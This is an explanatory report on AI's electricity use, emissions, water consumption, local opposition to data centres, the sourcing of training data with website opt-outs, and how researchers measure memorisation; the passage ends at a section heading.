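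Data centres currently account for only about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel worldwide. At 0.42 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the two estimates of AI's electricity use give 40 to 60 million tonnes for 2025, or between 0.1% and 0.2% of the same total. But the IEA lists data centres, along with road transport and aviation, among the few sectors whose emissions it expects to rise by 2030, when emissions from most other sectors need to be falling for governments to meet their climate targets.

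### Small prompts and a large total

A text prompt uses a fraction of a watt-hour, yet AI-focused data centres use about 150 TWh a year. Each side of the argument tends to quote one figure as though it disproved the other.

Spencer and Singh estimate how much electricity AI models would use if they handled all of the world's internet searches, about 10 billion a day. They assume a generous 1 Wh per query, three or four times what Google and OpenAI report, to allow for some heavier requests. The total would be 10 GWh a day, or about 3.6 TWh a year, which is less than 1% of what data centres use now.

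Aczel and colleagues estimate 15 TWh for a similar switch, because they assume more searches and an outdated 3 Wh per query. Elsewhere in the same report, they use 0.42 Wh. Even 15 TWh would be about 3% of the total.

Ordinary chat therefore cannot account for most of the electricity. Spencer and Singh infer that the new capacity must be for other work, such as training, video generation, agents and business uses that do not appear in public figures. The companies that publish their energy use per prompt have not said how they will divide their capacity among these uses.

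Agents could account for much of the gap. At 150 Wh per task, the rough reference value for a coding agent, 67 million tasks a day would use as much electricity as the 10 billion searches. A billion tasks a day would use about 55 TWh a year, more than a third of what AI-focused data centres use now. So a person who sends a few chat messages a day uses very little electricity, and critics are right to worry about the total but not to blame it on chat messages.

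### The rebound effect

Making AI more efficient may not reduce its total electricity use, because each use becomes cheaper and people may use it more. This increase in use is called the rebound effect. Suppose a company halves the energy needed for an answer. If people ask as many questions as before, total energy use also halves. If they ask 50% more, it falls by only 25%, and if they ask more than twice as many, it rises. This last case is known as the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient use of coal in England had not reduced the amount the country burned.

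Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025, even though the IEA reports that energy per task is falling tenfold a year. If nothing else had changed, people would have had to give the models 15 times as many tasks to cause that rise. The main providers reported three times as many active users. The rest of the increase presumably came from heavier use by each person, a shift to more demanding tasks, and training.

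Not all of this growth is rebound. Some people use AI more because the models have become more capable, and would have done so at the old prices. Companies also build data centres in anticipation of demand. There is good evidence that efficiency has not reduced the total so far. The evidence that efficiency caused the increase is weaker, because neither Aczel and colleagues nor the IEA measures how much of the growth is due to cheaper computing.

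Spencer and Singh's High Efficiency Case assumes that companies use better-sized models and more efficient equipment, while demand for AI follows the same path as in the central projection, with no rebound from the efficiency gains. Data centres then use 868 TWh in 2030, 8% less than in the central projection but still 79% more than in 2025. Aczel and colleagues recommend that organisations set themselves budgets for tokens, GPU time or kilowatt-hours, since a budget limits total use however efficient each request becomes.

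### Electricity prices

Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the places where they cluster than they do globally. Spencer and Singh report that it can be 20–30% in those places. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of the electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015 and more than all the country's urban households used. The grid operator has paused approvals for new connections around Dublin until 2028.

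A new data centre can raise or lower local electricity bills. Much of the cost of electricity is the fixed cost of power stations and wires, so the price per kWh depends on how many kWh that cost is spread over. For example, if a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kWh, the fixed cost is 10 cents per kWh. If a data centre buys another 250 million kWh from existing plants, that falls to 8 cents. But if the grid has to spend another $50 million a year on plants and lines to supply those extra kWh, it rises to 12 cents.

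Data centres draw power fairly steadily, with average demand at 75–90% of their peak, which helps utilities spread their fixed costs. But developers can build a data centre in a year or two, while a major transmission line or power station usually takes much longer. Developers also tend to reserve bigger connections than they need at first, so a utility may build for demand that arrives late or never. In Texas, requests to connect large users, most of them data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts (GW) in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW, and developers will certainly not build everything they have requested.

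The evidence on prices is mixed. Between 2019 and 2024, American states where electricity demand grew faster generally did not see larger price rises. Spencer and Singh warn that statewide averages can hide local effects, and the data end before much of the recent boom. Traders expect fairly flat wholesale prices in Texas until 2030, apparently because they think new solar, wind and batteries will keep up with demand.

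The clearest sign of pressure comes from PJM, the grid operator whose area includes northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre hub. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in future years. Prices reached the regulatory cap in the two most recent auctions that Spencer and Singh cover. The market's independent monitor named expected data-centre demand as a key cause, but delays in connecting new power stations and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

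Who pays is partly a political choice. Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed rules to make data centres bear more of the risk, such as minimum bills for up to 20 years or fees for closing early. Few states require data centres to cover the full cost, and Georgia's legislators dropped a bill that would have banned utilities from passing it on to other customers.

### On-site gas turbines

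Some developers burn natural gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take five to ten years. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) put the American pipeline of such projects at 47 GW. The IEA expects only about 15–27 GW to be built worldwide by 2030, and satellite images show that land clearing or construction has begun at only about a fifth of the projects. Developers who run without the grid also need 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because AI workloads cause sudden swings in power and turbines break down.

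The best-known dispute concerns xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company brought in gas turbines in 2024 because the grid could not yet supply all the power it wanted. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and accused xAI of running turbines without an air-pollution permit. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt from needing one. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

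Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black-led groups in Memphis challenged both the pollution and the lack of public oversight, and traces much of the present opposition to data centres to that campaign. AI's share of the world's carbon emissions, whether 0.1% or 0.2%, does not measure this harm to residents, which depends on where the turbines are and who lives downwind.

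### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

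Mahoney writes that voters everywhere else either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. But Trapnell reports that some of the measures in Illinois were advisory, and that one in Wisconsin only requires voter approval for developments that cost more than $450 million.

Mahoney reports that 77% of voters opposed data centres, and that more than half of the ballot measures began as citizens' initiatives. People who already had a grievance were presumably more likely to start one, so the result does not represent the whole country. But it is unlikely to be a fluke, since 71% of Ohioans polled by Bowling Green State University in October favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

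The voters' reasons overlap only partly with the environmental objection. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control, and Trapnell adds water, noise and strain on the grid. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills. Someone can vote against a data centre for any of these reasons and still use a chatbot every day. A town that bans data centres may send the developer elsewhere, which protects its residents but does not reduce global emissions.

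### Energy that AI might save

Defenders of AI reply that it could save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. This is about 3,600 TWh, three times what the IEA expects data centres to use that year, though much of the saving would be in fuel rather than electricity. In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that widespread adoption of AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times the emissions from data centres in its central projection.

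Both estimates depend on energy companies, factories and building owners adopting AI, but they often lack staff with digital skills, cannot get the data they need, or worry about privacy and security. In 2025 the IEA saw no momentum that would ensure widespread adoption and warned that the total effect could be marginal. Rebound effects could also cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport.

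The savings also come largely from a different kind of AI. The IEA's examples include finding methane leaks in satellite images, adjusting the fuel mix in cement kilns, planning vehicle routes, and controlling heating and air conditioning. Specialised models, usually much smaller than those behind chatbots, can do most of this work. The fuel a cement plant saves with such a model does not offset the electricity used elsewhere to generate videos.

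If AI makes the economy more productive, people will also have more to spend on other things that use energy. The IEA estimates that this extra growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which could cancel out the whole 3% saving.

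## How much water do the models use, and where does it matter?

Published estimates of the water used for one chatbot reply range from 0.26 millilitres (ml), about five drops, to more than half a litre. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers count only the water that evaporates at the data centre, while others add the water power stations use to generate its electricity. The highest estimates also assume far more electricity per reply than chatbots now use. A short exchange of text takes little water by any recent estimate, but on a hot day a large data centre can need more water than a small town can supply.

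### Where the water goes

Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Water consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. The difference is largest at power stations, which return most of the water they withdraw to its source, usually warmer. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives American averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed for each kWh generated.

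A data centre removes heat in two stages. First, air or a liquid carries the heat away from the chips. This consumes no water, even if the liquid is water, because it circulates in a sealed loop. The building then releases the heat outdoors, often through cooling towers. Some of the warm water in a tower evaporates, taking heat with it, and the rest recirculates. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators discard it after three to ten cycles and add fresh water. They often use drinking water, which is clean enough not to clog the pipes or breed bacteria. About 80% of the water that Google's data centres withdraw evaporates.

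Other operators cool with outside air and evaporate water only in hot weather. Dry coolers, which work like car radiators, use no water.

Making chips also requires very pure water. Li and colleagues left this out of their estimates for lack of public data, though they suspect the amount is significant. Morrison and colleagues attributed only 40,000 of the 15.9 million litres used for Olmo 3, about a quarter of one per cent, to making the hardware. That estimate is as rough as their figure for hardware emissions.

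### The bottle of water

The claim that a ChatGPT answer costs a bottle of water goes back to Li and colleagues, whose group includes Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside. They actually estimated that GPT-3 consumed a 500 ml bottle for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. They considered a request of up to 800 words with a reply of 150 to 300 words, assumed that it used 4 Wh of server energy, and calculated:

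Water consumed = server energy × (on-site rate + PUE × off-site rate)

Microsoft's American data centres averaged 0.55 litres per kWh on site and a PUE of 1.17, while power stations consumed an average of 3.14 litres per kWh. This gives 2.2 ml per response on site and 14.7 ml off site, or about 30 responses per bottle. Results by location ranged from 7.1 ml per response in Ireland to 47.5 ml in Washington State, almost entirely because the locations generate electricity differently.

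In September 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren's group, reported a higher figure of 519 ml, a little over one bottle, for a 100-word email written by GPT-4. Its figure for water per kWh was slightly lower than in the GPT-3 estimate, but its figure for electricity was 35 times as high, at 140 Wh. That is several hundred times what a short email would need today.

It is close, however, to the rough reference value of 150 Wh for one task by a coding agent, which evaporates about 0.6 litres of water at average American rates. The bottle is therefore a fair estimate for a long programming job, though a bad one for an email.

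Li and colleagues thought their assumption of 4 Wh per request was conservative, because tests on open models had suggested 10 to 16 Wh for a similar request. But their figure turned out to be high for short prompts, at about 17 times what Google measured.

### Google's five drops

Elsworth and colleagues put the water consumption of the median Gemini text prompt at 0.26 ml. They took the electricity that reaches the computers, leaving out cooling and other overhead, and multiplied it by the average on-site consumption of Google's data centres, 1.15 litres per kWh. As *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out, this excludes the water used to generate the electricity. Adding it at the American averages from Li and colleagues, and working out withdrawal as well, gives four possible figures for the same prompt:

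| | Consumed (ml) | Withdrawn (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| On site | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| At power stations | 0.75 | 10.5 |
| Total | about 1 | about 11 |

A bottle of water covers about 500 prompts on the fuller count of consumption. Someone who reported total water withdrawal instead would get a figure about 40 times Google's, even with correct arithmetic.

Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's figure as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 ml. The comparison is unfair, because those estimates include off-site water. The 45 ml is Mistral AI's figure for a 400-token response, and the 50 ml is the top of the range from Li and colleagues. Google's figure is 65 times lower than the American average of 16.9 ml from Li and colleagues. Lower energy use accounts for a factor of about 17, and leaving out the water used by power stations accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

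### Nearly ten litres per kilowatt-hour

Aczel and colleagues project that generating electricity for the world's data centres will have a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres in 2030, including 3.7 trillion for AI. Dividing the total by the projected 945 TWh of electricity gives 9.9 litres per kWh, more than eight times Google's on-site rate.

Google's rate covers only cooling at the data centre, while Aczel and colleagues count only the water needed to generate the electricity, so the two do not overlap. If every data centre also evaporated water at Google's rate, that would add roughly another trillion litres.

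Cooling at ordinary power stations cannot explain ten litres per kWh. The American average is 3.1 litres, or 4.35 in a more recent government-funded estimate that Li and colleagues cite. Aczel and colleagues do not break their global average down by source, but their figures for individual countries point to hydropower. The water footprint of electricity is nearly three times the global average in Brazil, where dams supply most of the electricity, and more than double the average in Canada, Switzerland and Sweden. In the United States it is well below average. Water evaporates from reservoirs, and researchers usually attribute that loss to the dam's electricity. Bioenergy probably raises the average too, since its water footprint per kWh is more than 30 times that of coal.

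The estimates by Li and colleagues show the same pattern within the United States. The researchers use 9.5 litres of water per kWh for Washington State, which gets most of its power from dams, and 1.3 for Texas.

It is debatable how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to a data centre. The reservoir loses about the same amount whether or not a new customer buys the power, and it may also store water for farms and cities. If a new data centre runs on extra gas or wind power, a global average that includes reservoirs will overstate its water use, perhaps several times over. Olmo 3's developers, for example, estimated 15.9 million litres, using a rate of 1.29 litres per kWh from their data centre and its power provider in Texas. The global average of Aczel and colleagues would give about 121 million litres for the same electricity.

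Low-carbon power can also use a lot of water. Brazil's electricity has a carbon footprint 77% below the global average despite its heavy water use, and replacing coal with bioenergy typically cuts emissions but consumes far more water. Wind and solar power have low carbon footprints and use little water.

### Saving water or saving electricity

An operator can nearly eliminate on-site water consumption by carrying heat to the outside air in a closed loop, as the data centre that trained Olmo 3 does. Elsworth and colleagues write that Google will mainly use air to cool all its new data centres in places with high water stress. These systems need more electricity for fans and chillers, especially in hot weather. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaporative cooling at one technology company's new campuses in Louisiana reduces electricity demand at the summer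 peak by 25–35% compared with dry cooling.

At the peak, a dry-cooled site would therefore draw between 1.33 and 1.54 kWh for every kWh drawn by an evaporatively cooled one. American power stations consume an average of 3.1 litres of water per kWh, so supplying the extra electricity would take 1.0 to 1.7 litres. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.7 kWh of heat, so a tower that relied entirely on evaporation would use roughly 1.5 litres per kWh. By this rough estimate, dry cooling saves little water overall in the hottest hours and mainly moves the consumption from the data centre to the power station. In Texas, where generating electricity uses less water, dry cooling would still save more than half the water.

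Moving water consumption from the data center to the power station can be worthwhile if the data center's town is short of water and the power station is not. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard therefore treat on-site and off-site water as separate problems, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

Some researchers give more weight to water used in places where it is scarce. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) estimated that small models used about 0.1 ml of water per request at each of several Asian campuses. When weighted for scarcity, the water used for a request at Huawei's campus in Horinger, in northern China, counted for 11.8 times as much as at a campus in Nusajaya, Malaysia. *Beyond Energy* (Shi, Shen and Ding, 2026) compared six regions in a similar way and found that the region with the lowest energy use had 47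 times the water impact of the region with the lowest water impact. A company that places its computing only where it uses the least energy could therefore have a high water impact.

### Masley's case against the water objection

The writer Andy Masley, in *The AI water issue is fake*, argues that people worry about AI's water use because they see large numbers without context. He estimates that American data centres of all kinds consumed 200–250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023 (a US gallon is 3.8 litres), or about 0.2% of the country's total consumption. This includes water used for cooling and for generating the centres' electricity. The data centres themselves consumed 50 million gallons a day on site, or 0.04% of the national total. He attributes about a fifth of each figure to AI. If data centres triple their electricity use by 2030, he expects on-site consumption to reach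 150 million gallons a day, or 0.12%.

Masley makes the same kind of comparison for Maricopa County, Arizona, a desert county that includes Phoenix and is attracting many data centres. Data centres use about 0.12% of the county's water and golf courses use 3.8%, and Masley estimates that the data centres bring in 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as the golf courses. He accepts that data centres need careful planning, like any large industrial building, but sees no reason to single them out or to boycott AI over water.

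Masley's argument is strongest about individual users. He puts the average American's water footprint, most of which comes from growing food, at 422 gallons (about 1,600 litres) a day. A hundred Gemini prompts consume about a tenth of a litre, including the water used to generate the electricity, which is less than 0.01% of that footprint. Even Zeke Hausfather's heavy use of a coding agent, at about 3 kWh a day, would consume 13 to 16 litres, or roughly 1%. Giving up chatbots would therefore save almost none of the water a person uses. Masley was still making this case in July 2026, in a podcast episode called *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*.

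The national percentages are less informative about the places that host data centres. Most of the fresh water that Americans consume goes to irrigation, and farmers seldom take it from the treated supply that data centres rely on. Han and colleagues expect data centres to consume 60–110 billion gallons a year on site by 2030 if their efficiency doesn't improve. Masley's forecast of 150 million gallons a day comes to 55 billion a year, which is not far below that range. But Han and colleagues compare their figure with consumption from public water systems alone, and get a share of 4–7% instead of 0.12%.

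Data centres' share of withdrawals from those systems is much smaller, at 0.6–1.1%. The shares differ because data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they take, while other customers consume about 12% and return the rest through the sewers.

### Pipes and peak days

Han, Ren and colleagues are more concerned about the hottest days than about annual totals. A utility has to build pipes, pumps and treatment works for the day of highest demand. Data centres with evaporative cooling need the most water during heatwaves, when everyone else also wants more. Their highest daily use is often six times their average and sometimes more than ten times. A site that averages half a million gallons a day may need three million on a hot day, and the utility has to reserve that capacity all year.

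Han and colleagues estimate that American utilities will need 697–1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if data centres keep using as much water per kWh as in 2024, or 227–604 million if water use per kWh falls by 10% a year. They compare the first range with New York City's supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day, but the city's figure is an average and theirs is for peak days, so the comparison makes the need look larger than it is. They value the new capacity at around $10 billion, or up to $58 billion if the industry grows fast.

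AI companies can afford this more easily than small utilities can, and some have agreed to pay. In Wisconsin, one developer asked for 1.2 million gallons a day from a town that had less than 2 million to spare, and had to fund more than $100 million in upgrades. Paying does not always secure water quickly, though. A data centre in Indiana may have to wait until 2031 for its full 8 million gallons a day, because the project to supply the area will take about six years.

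Where a utility cannot supply enough water, the operator usually has to choose dry cooling, which keeps the site's water use low but adds to electricity demand on hot afternoons.

### Newton County

Both sides cite Newton County, Georgia, as an example. In July 2025 the New York Times ran a story headlined "Meta built a data center next door. The neighbors' water taps went dry." Masley replies that sediment from the construction had clogged the groundwater supply. The data centre had not opened at the time and does not draw on local groundwater. He thinks Meta wronged the residents and owes them compensation, but any large building site could have done the same damage. The data centre now uses about 2% of the county's water.

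The county does have a shortage of water capacity, although the fear that cooling had emptied the taps was therefore mistaken. Han and colleagues report that another proposed data centre requested 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's entire surplus. A representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". Masley concedes that Newton County is the one place he has found where data centres seem to have contributed to higher water costs. In its documents, the authority lists Meta's second campus and other industrial customers among its reasons for bringing forward investments.

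### The corrected figure in "Empire of AI"

The best-known error in this debate concerns a data centre that Google proposed in Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people near Santiago in Chile. In her book "Empire of AI", the journalist Karen Hao wrote that the data centre could need more than a thousand times as much water as the district's population. Masley (2025) questioned the figure in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, and Hao and a colleague in Chile traced the mistake to a government document that labelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is a thousand litres, so the document understated residents' water use by a factor of a thousand, putting it at about 0.16 litres per person a day, less than a glass of water.

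Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December 2025, and the book now states that the data centre could use more water than the entire population. Google's environmental report had stated that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 1.045 times the 5.10 billion litres that residents used in 2019.

Masley's estimate is 0.22 times the residents' use, and 3% of the municipal system that supplies them. Masley and Hao still differ over whether to use the legal maximum or a likely average. Hao kept the maximum because she found no scientific consensus on how far to discount it, and because companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for instance, asked to increase the permitted water use of three data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48%, citing rising temperatures. The maximum is the right number for a utility that has to guarantee the supply, but Masley's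 figure is probably closer to what the site would take in a year, since few data centres run at their limit all year.

Hao also changed "consume" to "use" in a global projection. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, or half as much as the United Kingdom withdraws. The figure comes from Li and colleagues, who project withdrawals of 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres. They estimate consumption at 0.38–0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much, because power stations return nearly all the water they withdraw.

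### Missing data

Outsiders often have to argue about permits because companies do not publish their actual water use. One city in Oregon went to court to keep Google's water use secret, Undark (2025) reported in a story first published by WIRED. Han and colleagues found annual figures for companies running about 86% of the computing load at the largest operators' own sites. The figures covered only 22% for firms that rent out data-centre space, which use more electricity in total. Operators in both groups rarely disclose their peak demand, so the researchers pieced it together from government records and planning documents.

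Official forecasts can also be badly wrong. Microsoft's data centre at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Aczel and colleagues describe 2021 as a year of severe drought. That amount would supply only about 1,400 people for the year at 160 litres a day each, which supports Masley's view that the volumes are usually modest. But it was at least four times what residents had been told to expect, and local farmers have opposed the site's water use ever since.

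## What material were the models trained on, and how much of it can they reproduce?

The consent objection depends on how companies got their training material. They took most of it from the public web without asking, and some from pirated books. More recently they have paid for some books and news archives. Critics also object that the models can reproduce works they were trained on. Some models can reproduce nearly all of a famous novel, but only short fragments of most books.

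### Where the material came from

Most training text comes from web crawls, in which a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected hundreds of billions of pages since 2008, and developers filter its archive to remove duplicates, poor text and personal details. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, traced three popular filtered collections to their source websites. The largest, Dolma, covers about 45 million web domains. Neither Common Crawl nor the developers asked the owners of those sites for permission. Owners can tell the crawler to stay away, but if they don't, their permission is assumed. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) calls this assumption "opt-in by default".

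The three collections are public, so anyone can look up which sites they contain. Companies that keep their data secret have still admitted using the web. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) note in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that the developers of many of the biggest models, from GPT to Llama, acknowledge this in their own papers.

Developers of image generators have relied on collections of links. The best known, LAION-5B, lists the addresses of more than five billion captioned pictures, which each developer has to download. Neither compiling the list nor downloading the pictures involves asking the photographer or artist. Owners can at least keep a picture from anyone who uses the list later by taking it offline.

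The code used for training comes mainly from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. OpenAI reported in 2021 that it had trained Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, on 54 million of them. It did not ask the programmers for permission. BigCode, an open research project, limited its collection, The Stack, to code under permissive licences and let programmers look up their code and ask for its removal.

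Few recent books are legally available in full on the web, so several developers turned to shadow libraries, online collections of pirated books and papers. One such collection, Books3, contains nearly 200,000 books. Meta disclosed in its paper on the first version of Llama, its family of models, that it had used Books3 for training. Developers later became more secretive, and much of what outsiders know about the books they used comes from lawsuits. According to a June 2025 ruling in a case brought by authors, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The company paid for these copies, which mattered in court, but it did not ask for the authors' permission to use either the pirated or the purchased books.

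Developers asked permission to use training material only when they licensed archives. OpenAI, for instance, announced in July 2023 that it had licensed part of the Associated Press's text archive. But an archive's owner can often sell access without consulting the people who wrote the articles or took the photographs.

### How a website refuses

Website owners who don't want their pages collected for training usually use robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site that specifies which pages crawlers may visit. The convention dates from 1994. To block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, the owner adds one line with its name and another that disallows the whole site. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it.

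The owner also has to know the name of every crawler. A site that blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but admits Common Crawl's CCBot still ends up in an archive that OpenAI or anyone else can download. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, studied websites in five European countries. Among sites that refused AI crawlers by name, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

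Newer signals let website owners specify which uses they allow, without listing individual crawlers. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt where owners can permit search but refuse AI training. The TDM Reservation Protocol offers a similar option in a separate file or in the page itself. These signals matter most in the European Union, where the law lets owners refuse data mining in a machine-readable form.

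All of these apply to a website, but an author often has no website or has work on many. Opt-out registers are meant to solve this. The start-up Spawning let artists search LAION's collection for their pictures and register an objection. Stability AI agreed to respect these objections when it trained the third version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but it had already trained the first two versions on the pictures.

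A refusal that comes after training has limited effect, because deleting a page from the collection does not change the finished model. The model's weights do not store each page in a separate place, so the only sure remedy is to train a new model without it. Even a new model may be trained on an old collection. The three collections that Longpre and colleagues studied contain only pages gathered by June 2023, and OpenAI did not publish GPTBot's name until that August.

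### "Consent in Crisis"

Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, measured how quickly website owners began to refuse the use of their content. They used the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages to track the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 domains from January 2016 to April 2024.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites that completely shut out at least one of the main AI developers or web archives. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and it reached nearly 45% for news sites in that group.

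Website owners blocked some crawlers much more often than others. In C4, the oldest of the three collections, sites supplying 26% of the text from the largest sources blocked OpenAI, while sites supplying 4% blocked Meta and sites supplying 1% blocked Google's search crawler. The owners evidently still wanted people to find their pages through search. A developer less well known than OpenAI faced fewer refusals for doing the same thing.

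Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt and restricted about 45% of the text in C4. The two often contradicted each other, and most crawlers do not read terms of service. The study is now mainly useful as a record of a sudden change in 2023 and 2024. It does not show that owners had consented before then, and the researchers expressly made no such claim.

### Whose decision is it?

Much more recently, in October 2026, Lawenda checked almost 3.45 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that refused AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These rates are probably too low, because his lists of sites came from Common Crawl and so left out many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.3% refused, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list.

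Lawenda's data suggest that most owners have never changed a setting, so these low rates are weak evidence that they do not mind. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, appears to have switched on a refusal by default in August or September 2026, and by October at least 60% of its Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops carried one. That default accounts for 78% of the refusals on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak one. Squarespace leaves the choice to its customers, and 0.19% of its live sites in the study had refused.

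So silence is weak evidence of consent, and even a refusal is sometimes weak evidence of an objection. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many did not know about these tools or had no control over the robots.txt file on the site that hosted their work.

Popular sites refuse far more often. Of the 131 German sites in the study that rank among the world's 10,000 most visited, 31% refused. Lawenda also cites Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, who found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A developer that respects these wishes will therefore lose a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

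### Do crawlers obey?

In early 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a busy university website. They put up three increasingly strict versions of the file, each for two weeks, and found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Across the whole study, they tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. Crawlers that collect data for AI complied more than those of ordinary search engines but less than those of marketing firms, while AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some apparent violations came from other bots using a reputable crawler's name.

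Kim and colleagues describe an earlier, much smaller test whose results were more favourable to the AI companies. Seven AI bots visited the test site. Six came from companies that had promised to obey robots.txt, and all six did. The seventh came from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which had made no such promise, and it ignored the file.

Figures from TollBit look worse, though the company sells content licences and monitors bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3%. Digiday gave TollBit's figure for the last quarter of that year as 30%, but published accounts of that figure disagree.

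Such totals can mix two kinds of bot. A training crawler collects pages for a future model, while a fetcher retrieves a page when a user asks a chatbot about it. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the fetchers that TollBit identified in Europe reached pages that were off limits, according to PPC Land. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT's fetcher (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*). A publisher who is losing readers can fairly complain about a high figure for fetchers, but the figure does not show that the company trained on the pages.

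This evidence suggests that the large companies' declared training crawlers now mostly behave as the companies promise. It provides little information about crawlers that hide their identity, and current compliance does not excuse what companies collected before owners had a practical way to refuse.

### Newer licensing standards

Recent standards let owners set conditions for use as well as refuse it. RSL 1.0, which co-creators of the web-feed format RSS published in December 2025, lets a site state its licence terms in machine-readable form. A crawler can then present a token to show that it has a licence (*Aegon*, 2026). But companies do not have to take part. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) points out that publishers can request payment through RSL but cannot enforce it unless a network company such as Cloudflare blocks crawlers that refuse. It also questions whether new signals can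 reach the millions of research papers already published under licences that permit reuse.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a common vocabulary for preferences about AI. The working group's charter rules out enforcement, according to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes its own protocol. In September 2026, another group at the task force adopted a draft that would let bots prove their identity with a digital signature. This would help sites catch impostors, but the sites would still have to block them.

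### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a particular passage from its training data, and extraction means getting the model to write that passage out. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, as the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026).

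In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens of a text, or about 75 words, and gives the model the first 50. The older version checks whether the model's most likely continuation matches the next 50 exactly. Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed calculating the probability of an exact match. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researcher can run the real passage through it once, note the probability of each correct token, and multiply:

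Probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the probability of the whole 50-token continuation is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 98.6% per token, the model reproduces the continuation word for word about half the time. A high score therefore requires a probability close to 100% for nearly every correct token, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the text.

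The probabilities also reveal passages that the older test misses. Given a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, one of Meta's first Llama models produces the exact continuation about one time in seven. The older test would have counted this as a failure because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

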